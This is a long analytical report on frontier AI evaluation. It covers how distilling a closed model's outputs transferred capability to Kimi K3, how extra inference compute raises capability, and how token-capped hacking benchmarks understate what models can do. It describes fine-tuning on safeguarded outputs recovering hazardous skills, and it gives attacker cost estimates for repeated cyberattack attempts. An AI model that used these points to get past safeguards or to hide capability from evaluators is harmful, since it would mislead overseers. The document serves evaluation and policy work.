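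Direct evidence also shows that safeguards on outputs only partly prevent copying. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on outputs that had passed a closed model's safeguards recovered about 40% of the gap in hazardous capability between the open model and an unrestricted closed one. Uneven transfer may well have held K3 back somewhat, but a developer should not count on it when deciding whether a closed model is safe to release.

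### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later Moonshot had largely closed the gap on its own hacking test. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81%, against 33% for K3. Removing cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data had lowered its score from 90.5%.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which included much more reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence against treating K3's weakness at hacking as a lasting effect of what Claude refused to write. The base model was capable of supporting strong hacking skills, and Moonshot developed them within months. Moonshot may also have used new distilled data, but the added reinforcement learning fits Lambert's account of where most progress now comes from.

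It also shows how quickly an evaluation can go out of date. Anyone who relied on the July test of K3 would have badly underestimated an October model built on the same base.

Moonshot deserves some credit for removing the data, because few developers of open-weight models have deliberately given up performance in this way and said by how much. But the effect was modest. A model that passes four-fifths of a hacking test is still good at hacking, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune it on the kind of material Moonshot left out. Removing data makes more sense for skills that are hard to relearn from public sources than for hacking, where practice material is plentiful and a computer can check each attempt.

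### Countermeasures and government action

Anthropic has responded to the campaigns by using software that looks for signs of distillation, tightening checks on the types of account that distillers most often abused, and exchanging technical information with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It is also working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful as training data without making them worse for ordinary customers.

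The three US agencies recommend similar detection and information sharing. They also want companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the resulting data less useful. This could interfere with outside evaluation. Anthropic describes distillation traffic as large numbers of repetitive requests about a few valuable skills, which could also describe a dangerous-capability test run through a public interface. If a developer mistook an evaluator for a distiller and quietly weakened the answers, the evaluator would underestimate the model and have no way of knowing. Developers that adopt this measure should exempt recognised evaluators and confirm the exemption to them.

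Lambert doubts that any of this can stop distillation while companies sell access to their models through APIs. A company could offer its best model only in its own products, but he expects no leading developer to stop selling API access soon. He thinks limits on chip sales would do more.

In an April 2026 White House memorandum, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time as American companies got better at detection. The planned measures include warning AI companies about foreign distillation attempts, helping them coordinate and exploring ways to hold those responsible to account, according to the security association ASIS. TechRadar's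 *'Extraction and distillation'* reports that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that the plan would worry Chinese companies. Just Security's article agrees that defensive measures alone do them almost no harm, and proposes penalties in three stages. The government would first put the three companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. It would then bar American cloud providers from selling them computing power for AI training, and finally impose full financial sanctions. The article acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and that companies on such lists have set up new subsidiaries within weeks.

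By July, American officials were openly threatening investigations and sanctions. These might discourage the next campaign, and the restrictions on computing power would slow a company's own research as well as its distillation. None of these measures would affect K3, whose weights are already on other people's computers.

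## How spending more compute at inference raises capability

Anyone who can run a model can make it more capable by spending more compute on each task, whether by letting it reason for longer, make many attempts, or work for hours as an agent with tools. On one science test, models matched others that had about ten times their training compute by writing about 14 times as many tokens. There is limited evidence that inference can replace much more training than that, and the benefit depends heavily on whether someone can tell when the model has succeeded.

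### Longer reasoning

Each step a reasoning model writes becomes part of the input for its next step. Forethought's essay reproduces the chart OpenAI used to announce its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Accuracy on AIME problems kept rising as the model used more compute, but the compute scale was logarithmic, so each equal gain took several times as much compute as the one before. For example, if a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points, the next 10 points take another tenfold increase, or a hundredfold in total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives this pattern mathematically by treating reasoning as a partly random search through skills the model has learned.

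A model needs training to make good use of the extra text. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, had to fine-tune a model to revise its own answers because simply asking models to do so was not effective. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, notes that the developers of later reasoning models changed the training as well as the token budget. The results from those models therefore don't show that any model would improve by writing more.

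Longer reasoning follows a single line of thought. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* points out that if the model misreads the problem at the start, it can recover only by noticing the mistake and revising. Snell and colleagues found that a long series of revisions worked best on easy questions, where the first answer was usually nearly right. On hard questions, a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked better.

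### Repeated attempts

Each fresh attempt lets the model start differently. To measure how much this helps, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers to each problem in *Large Language Monkeys*. They counted a problem as solved if any of its answers was right, and called the share of problems solved "coverage", which is pass@k averaged over all problems. Their benchmarks included MATH (competition mathematics), CodeContests (competitive programming) and SWE-bench Lite (bugs in real software).

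| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

With 250 attempts per problem, a much weaker DeepSeek model solved more of SWE-bench Lite than the best system at the time, which solved 43% in one attempt. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper than a single attempt with another model. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the set for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

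Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows this curve, where k is the number of attempts:

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Both constants are negative, so coverage approaches 100% more and more slowly. Fitting the curve to the two SWE-bench results in the table gives a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. The fitted curve predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the measured 29.6%. The fit was poorer on some other tasks, and the curve can't describe the Pythia models' results on CodeContests at all. Even 10,000 attempts did not make up for those models' weakness on that task. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training.

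The 57% for Pythia-160M may overstate its ability. MATH grades only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as correct. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct answers to simpler mathematics problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, but those answers came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a far stronger model.

High coverage is useful only if somebody can find the right answer among the wrong ones. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to choose one answer per problem without knowing the solutions, either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range, accuracy rose from 40.5% to 41.4% with the method that improved most.

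More attempts can even make the chosen answer worse, as Emadi notes in reviewing work on voting. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. A majority vote over 101 attempts would then be right only about 2% of the time.

When right answers are rare, an imperfect check can also accept more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the check accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Only about one in eleven accepted answers is right, and more attempts don't change that proportion. Automatic checks can be faulty too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code.

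A system can save compute by scoring unfinished attempts and continuing only the promising ones. But it may abandon every attempt that would have led to a correct answer, and then more compute won't help. Snell and colleagues matched ordinary repeated attempts with as little as a quarter of the compute by choosing a method to suit each question's difficulty. However, they estimated difficulty from 2,048 answers per question and didn't count the compute used to generate those answers in the comparison.

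### Long runs with tools

An agent reasons about what to do next, uses a tool such as a command line, reads the result, and repeats. This can achieve things that more reasoning alone cannot, because the tools supply new information. For example, a model can scan a server it has never contacted to find out which programs are running on it, which it couldn't deduce by reasoning.

Errors can accumulate over a long run. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its chance of finishing rises to 90%. Irregular found Kimi K3 weaker than the best closed models at recovering from mistakes.

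Memory is the other main limit. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent adds every action and result to that text. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes research agents that make hundreds of tool calls to answer one question, and reports that performance falls sharply as the text grows, in some cases well before the window is full. Agents therefore use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary so the work can continue. *Slipstream* (2026) calls this the dominant approach in recent agent software.

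Some agents summarise their context only when the window is nearly full, and by then old and mistaken text may have misled the model for many steps. Others summarise at fixed intervals, which can erase details while the agent is partway through a subtask.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) measures the harm from replacing an agent's history with a summary. It takes records of successful long runs, makes this replacement at some point, and has the agent finish the task. Claude Opus 5, the best of twelve models, succeeded 68.5% of the time, and the average was 56.7%. Some of the failures might have happened with the full history too, since a model that has solved a task once won't solve it every time. But agents that lost information often repeated work they had already done until the budget ran out, so part of a larger budget would have gone to the same repetition.

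Developers can train models to work better with summarised memory. *CompactionRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for completing tasks with summarised memory, so the model learned both to do the tasks and to write useful summaries. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 improved, but the gains did not consistently carry over to runs without summaries. How much a model gains from a long run therefore depends partly on whether its training resembled the way people use it.

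### Trading training compute for inference compute

Snell and colleagues asked whether a developer should spend extra compute on a larger model or on more inference with a small one. Suppose the larger model has M times as many parameters and the same training data. It takes M times as much compute to train and M times as much to run for each token. To use the same total compute, the small model can multiply its inference by

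M + 3 × (M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model processes in use, divided by the number it was trained on. The 3 is the ratio of training to inference compute per token. With M = 14, the size difference in their experiment, the formula gives:

| R | Inference multiplier for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

They tested this on MATH with a version of Google's PaLM 2. Extra inference generally beat the larger model on easy and medium questions, or when R was low. On the hardest questions it helped very little, and the larger model was usually the better choice. They concluded that the two kinds of compute are not "1-to-1 exchangeable". The comparison somewhat favoured the small model, because the larger one had only one attempt at each question.

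For an attacker with a single task, R is tiny. If the task takes 100 million tokens and training took 10 trillion, the multiplier is about 3.9 million. Nobody would use that much inference, so what matters in practice is how much extra the model can use before it stops improving.

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated in 2023 how spending more compute at inference raises capability for several methods, mostly using other researchers' experiments. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their results in orders of magnitude, and the table below converts them to multiples. Tree search means exploring possible moves and replies, as a chess program does.

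| Method | Most training compute saved | Extra inference compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search in games | 40 times | 40 times |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. The tradeoff extends much further when answers take little compute to check, which is worrying for hacking. These estimates predate reasoning models, and Villalobos and Atkinson had no figure for the effect of written-out reasoning.

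The exchange rate also explains why ordinary use reveals little of what a model can do. In Epoch AI's example, a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving customers. If ten times the training compute lets it cut inference tenfold at the same quality, it can use 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. A company with many customers therefore has a reason to train more and use less inference per answer. Someone with one valuable task has the opposite incentive, to use more inference on that task.

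### A newer estimate, corrected

Ruiloba Portilla collected results from reasoning models and others on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score of 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The essay calls this difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its own token counts give a smaller figure:

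1,600,000 / 111,300 ≈ 14.4

log₁₀ 14.4 ≈ 1.16

The correct figure is therefore about 1.2 orders of magnitude. For the difference to be 1.4, a factor of 25, the weaker models would have needed 2.8 million tokens. The corrected estimate is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, but it means that inference substitutes for training somewhat better than the essay reports.

Even 14 overstates the extra compute, because it is a ratio of tokens and a smaller model uses less compute per token. If developers follow the Chinchilla law, ten times the training compute produces a model with about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as many parameters, so the smaller model needs only 14.4/3.2 ≈ 4.5 times as much inference compute. But OpenAI's two gpt-oss models differ about ninefold in training compute and only 1.4-fold in active parameters. With that ratio of active parameters, the factor would be about 10.

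Long texts raise the cost again. Brown and colleagues use a fuller formula that includes the work of relating each token to earlier text:

inference compute per token ≈ 2 × (N + 2 × layers × width × context length)

A network's layers are its successive stages, and its width is how many numbers represent each token between them. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so its compute per token doubles from its short-context level once the context reaches about 30,000 tokens. A small model that has to write much more may therefore lose part of its compute advantage.

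The GPQA result is also only one data point from one test. Ruiloba Portilla had to estimate the training compute of most closed models, and grouped models into broad bands. The token counts cover all 198 questions, so even the weaker models averaged no more than about 8,000 tokens per question, far fewer than the hundred million an agent might work through.

### The same budget for a larger and a smaller model

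The two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them together and each has several levels of reasoning effort. Ruiloba Portilla found that gpt-oss-120b scored higher than gpt-oss-20b at every token budget. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model also gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, where an agent uses tools to help simulated customers, the smaller model gained more.

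Ruiloba Portilla suggests that spending more tokens helps the smaller model more on easier tasks, because they are within its reach, and the larger model more on harder and longer tasks. The pattern is rough, and each rate of gain is based on only two effort levels. If it holds, inference is a poor substitute for training on the hardest tasks. Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite, that inference replaces training most effectively on those tasks. But a smaller model can't catch up by spending more tokens if the larger one gains more from every increase.

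### Ord's argument about compute thresholds

The philosopher Toby Ord made the case that inference could undermine compute thresholds in Forethought's essay of February 2025. He offered this rule of thumb, in orders of magnitude:

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

If someone runs a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, although its training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American states'. Ord thinks people might first do this for a few important tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons.

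Ruiloba Portilla wrote the reply during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Ord's example is exactly at that limit, so if he is right, a model that the ban would allow could do the same work as one trained with a thousand times as much compute.

Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every half-year examined, and that models trained with more compute scored higher at any given token budget. Training therefore limits what inference can achieve. Epoch AI likewise says that the trade-off between training and inference compute works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

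This is good evidence against extending Ord's formula indefinitely, but the ceilings are less certain than they look. Most of the curves join the ten best models at each token budget, so they compare different models rather than one model given more tokens. Scores also have to level off as they approach 100%. The token budget at which scores peaked generally grew over time, so a ceiling measured in 2024 may not apply to a newer model with the same training compute.

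Ord had accepted part of this before Ruiloba Portilla wrote. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later version of his essay, Ord (2025) says that plateaus are common and that the shift to inference does not necessarily mean abandoning compute thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute. He adds that companies are finding ways to use much more inference compute before reaching a plateau. His example is OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. But these are different models, so the comparison mixes the effects of inference with those of better training. On the same puzzles, o3 itself scored between 76% and 88%, depending on its settings.

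The corrected GPQA estimate implies that each order of magnitude of extra tokens replaces about 0.86 orders of magnitude of training compute, slightly more than Ord's 0.7. The disagreement is over how far that rate continues. Ruiloba Portilla measured it across one order of magnitude of training compute, but Ord's example depends on it holding across nearly three.

Neither side has data on dangerous tasks. Ruiloba Portilla's benchmarks mostly cover science, mathematics and programming, and the analysis leaves out repeated attempts, the method with the widest range in Villalobos and Atkinson's table. Ruiloba Portilla's reply is therefore weakest for short hacking tasks, where success is easy to check. Ord's argument is weaker for biological weapons, even though he uses them as an example, because checking results is so slow. It is also weaker for long attacks on a network, which require a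 model to recover from its own mistakes. McFadyen and colleagues tested larger token budgets on both short and long hacking tasks, which gives more direct evidence than any general benchmark can.

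## What evaluations with capped budgets miss

Most evaluations stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, and on hacking tasks that limit now hides much of what the best models can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they studied on short hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens per run. On medical questions, extra tokens made almost no difference. Capped evaluations understate ability the most for recent models and on long tasks.

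### Testing with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues used seven benchmarks and 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tested on the five general benchmarks: TerminalBench (work at a command line), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations marked against doctors' criteria). For hacking, the team reused AISI's existing results, which covered ten models on the 71 capture-the-flag exercises and five on The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack.

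Budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per run for Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million for The Last Ones. They are this large partly because they include the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent rereads its history at every step.

Each model made five runs on each hacking task. On the general benchmarks it made ten, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. When its working text passed 130,000 tokens, software replaced the older part with a summary. A run ended when the model used up its budget, gave essentially the same answer three times in a row, or got feedback that it had succeeded. In the hacking runs, the model always got feedback on whether it had completed the task, but not on partial progress.

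Evaluators rarely report a token budget, so the team also had to work out what a usual one is. Of the 61 published sources it checked, 42 gave no token limit. Evaluations on the two software benchmarks usually limit time or the number of turns, so the team converted those limits into tokens by measuring how many tokens its own models had used when they reached those limits.

### Gains beyond the usual limit

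The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual budget and the largest one tested. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
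| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, the models improved almost as fast as on FrontierMath, though a rate estimated from such a small increase is rough. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The usual software budgets are already large, so they capture most of the gain.

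The FrontierMath result is the least reliable because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied between models by about as much as the average gain.

For the hacking tasks, the team checked whether scores were still rising at the cap. It counted a model as levelling off if, over the last doubling of the budget, its score rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. None of the ten models had levelled off on the capture-the-flag exercises. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. The other two had levelled off, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

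An earlier study by AISI and Irregular, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That gain, about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings, could take the model across a capability threshold without any change to its weights.

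The study also found that on about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks, no model succeeded until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that no tested model could solve those tasks.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

A task that takes a person longer usually involves more steps, and an agent uses tokens at every step. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, by any model, and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. Token use grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, even when the agent wastes very few.

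No model completed The Last Ones, an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million tokens per hour of expert work. At that rate, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would stop an agent after the equivalent of 1 hour and 40 minutes. The agent could finish a one-hour task but not a ten-hour one, however capable it was, so its failure on the longer task would be very little evidence about its ability.

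AISI summarises a model's ability with a time horizon, the length of task (in human time) that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models in its analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is very uncertain. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so the estimate is probably longer than any task the models attempted.

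A shortage of tokens also doesn't explain every failure on long tasks. If it did, then given how token use grows with task length, a budget 20 times as large should have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. The suite's lack of longer tasks may explain some of the difference. The rest suggests that models also fail long tasks for other reasons, such as mistakes they don't notice.

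Some work needs far more than 50 million tokens. AISI reports that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode work that would take an engineer weeks. MirrorCode is an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those figures rise much more steeply with task length than AISI's measurements do, so they are a poor basis for choosing a budget.

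### Why caps understate newer models more

A newer model can beat an older one in three ways, which McFadyen and colleagues measured separately:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model can solve in at least two runs.
- **Efficiency** is how few tokens it writes to solve a task within its reach.
- **Reliability** is how often it succeeds on those tasks.

Newer models did better on all three measures in the capture-the-flag exercises. Between the oldest model, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, and the newest, Mythos Preview from April 2026, the estimated chance that an average task was within reach rose by 49 percentage points. Success on tasks within reach rose by 22 percentage points, and the number of tokens the models wrote to solve them fell by about three-quarters. On the 27 exercises within every model's reach, that number fell by about 60%.

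The analysis covered six benchmarks and excluded The Last Ones, which is a single task. Reach improved on all six and reliability on five. Efficiency improved on only four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

A more efficient model gets further before the cap stops it, so the cap hides less of its ability. But when a model can also solve harder tasks, many of those tasks need more tokens than the cap allows, so the test doesn't show that the model can solve them. On the hacking exercises, the second effect was stronger. Newer models' scores almost always rose more with each tenfold increase in tokens.

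Caps can distort the apparent speed of progress as well as the apparent level of capability. Among models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At that ratio, a doubling time of four months under the smaller budget would be two and a half months under the larger one.

Small budgets made more sense for earlier models. According to AISI, many of them lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and stopped improving early, so a larger budget mostly added cost. AISI says this changed in November 2025, when new models began to make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens.

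Some newer models are so strong that even a small cap no longer hides their ability on the existing exercises. With 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, in every run. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth in every run without the cap. AISI keeps the cap for tracking trends because it makes models comparable over time, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. This use is reasonable as long as nobody treats the capped result as the most a model can do.

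Harder tests leave more room for error. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, though a set-up error gave it a head start and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking.

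FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real software and hardware, also requires models to find their own way in to the target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol, since its successful runs cost much less at the same price per token. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and an evaluator still has to find out whether the model lacked the ability or the budget to solve them.

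### When ten runs show no success

Even with a generous budget, a small number of runs can miss a capability. Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten runs at a task and all ten fail. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10. The highest success rate that ten failures leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

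p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failures in a row are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. If all five runs fail, the limit is 45%. McFadyen's team had five runs for each hacking task. For larger numbers of runs, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, so a rate of about 3% is still plausible after 100 failures.

An attacker may make many more attempts than the evaluator did. As the table shows, ten test runs can easily miss a success rate high enough to matter over 100 attempts.

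| True success rate | Chance that all ten test runs fail | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 39% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% |
| 3% | 74% | 95% |
| 10% | 35% | Over 99.9% |

Ruling this out by testing alone is impractical. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, an evaluator would need about 5,800 test runs without a success, or 58 for each attempt the attacker might make. AISI's price for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 is $85, so testing a single task this way would cost about $500,000.

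Evaluators can get evidence with less compute by looking at partial progress. A model that always stalls at step 11 of The Last Ones is more reassuring than one that usually stalls there but twice reaches step 30, even though neither has finished. The average alone can mislead. For example, Kimi K3 completed one of its ten runs, and if UK AISI and CAISI had stopped after five of them, they would have had an even chance of missing the success.

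McFadyen's definition of reach needs the same caution. Requiring two successes makes sense for tracking progress because it excludes flukes. But a model with a 10% success rate on a task would succeed at least twice in five runs only 8% of the time, and an attacker needs just one success. A list of the tasks within a model's reach is therefore an incomplete list of what someone could do with it.

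Ten runs are also too few to distinguish models of similar ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, the first time any model had done so. A later version completed it in six of ten. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's other network at the time, which the earlier one could not, and this is better evidence of improvement.

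The calculation for 100 attempts assumes that the attempts are independent and that failures do little harm to the attacker. The first assumption is wrong if the model lacks knowledge the task requires. Whether the second holds depends on the target. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, but the first failed attempts on a well-monitored network may alert its defenders.

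### The falling price of an attempt

A single run is inexpensive even with a large budget. In the study by AISI and Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular, which allowed 1,000 turns instead, paid under $1 on average for easy challenges, up to $20 for most hard ones and nearly $100 for a few. According to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success on Zero Energy cost about $50 and took 5 hours 18 minutes. A hundred runs at $85 each would cost $8,500, which a criminal group could easily afford.

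The price of a given level of performance is also falling quickly, though the exact rate is unknown. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of general tests, and fitted a trend for the cheapest model able to reach each of several scores. The cost of running the index is more informative than the price per token, because some models need far fewer tokens than others to do the same work.

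The median price fall was 73-fold per year. Giving more weight to the more precise trends raised this to 32,000-fold, mostly because OpenAI's very expensive o1 distorted the trend for one score. Without that score, the weighted figure was 27-fold. Epoch AI's estimates, which Ruiloba Portilla also cites, range from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold.

A year after a run costs $85, these rates would give the following prices for the same performance:

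| Yearly fall in price | Price after a year |
|---|---|
| 9 times | $9.44 |
| 27 times | $3.15 |
| 73 times | $1.16 |
| 900 times | $0.09 |

Even the slowest of these falls would let an attacker make nine times as many attempts for the same money. But the estimates track the price of a level of performance rather than the price of a particular model, and part of the fall comes from new models that do the same work for less. An old evaluation can therefore still be accurate about the model it tested but be a poor guide to who can now afford the capability.

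The estimates also come from general benchmarks, and the few price comparisons available for hacking vary a lot. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about a 45-fold drop. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, only about a 2.5-fold drop. These figures use advertised prices, which may differ from what users pay.

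Evaluators also have to pay for runs on many tasks. At $10 per run, five runs at each of the 71 capture-the-flag exercises would cost about $3,550 per model. That is little compared with the cost of developing a leading model, so cost is a weak reason for a developer to use a small cap on tests of this kind. It is a better reason not to test every task with a billion tokens, especially since each doubling of the budget improves results only about as much as the last.

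Irregular suggests finding a sensible limit by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. The cost per success is high when the budget is very small, because few runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point.

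This works well for estimating the cost of an attack but poorly for finding the limit of a model's ability. An attacker with one valuable target may be willing to pay much more than the lowest cost per success, and an evaluator who stops at that point would miss what the attacker could do.

### Feedback on correctness

Telling a model whether its answer is right may seem unrealistic, since a real user often doesn't know. This objection matters for Humanity's Last Exam, where raising the budget beyond the usual level added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. But feedback made almost no difference to the gain on FrontierMath (11.9 points with it, 11.4 without) or TerminalBench (1.2 with, 1.3 without).

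This is probably because models can run code in FrontierMath and TerminalBench to check whether something works. In Humanity's Last Exam they had no tools, so feedback was the only outside sign that an answer was wrong. On TerminalBench, models got 90% of their gain from resubmitting within 5 submissions with feedback, compared with 14 without it.

Success was still easier in the runs without feedback than in ordinary use, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro scores did not change. A small trial suggested that another model could often pick out the right answer on some benchmarks.

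All the hacking runs included feedback, so we can't directly measure how much it helped. But an attacker would normally know when an attack had worked, so the objection matters much less for hacking than for biology, where checking results is slow.

### Where more tokens stop helping

On some benchmarks, scores stop rising as the token budget grows. All six models levelled off on HealthBench before reaching its usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and Ruiloba Portilla found similar limits on several general benchmarks. A modest cap misses little on these benchmarks. AISI also cites results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggesting that gains at very large budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

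How a run ends helps show whether the budget limited it. On HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer. More tokens would not have helped those runs unless something had prompted the model to try a different approach. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used up the whole budget, so a larger budget might have produced more successes.

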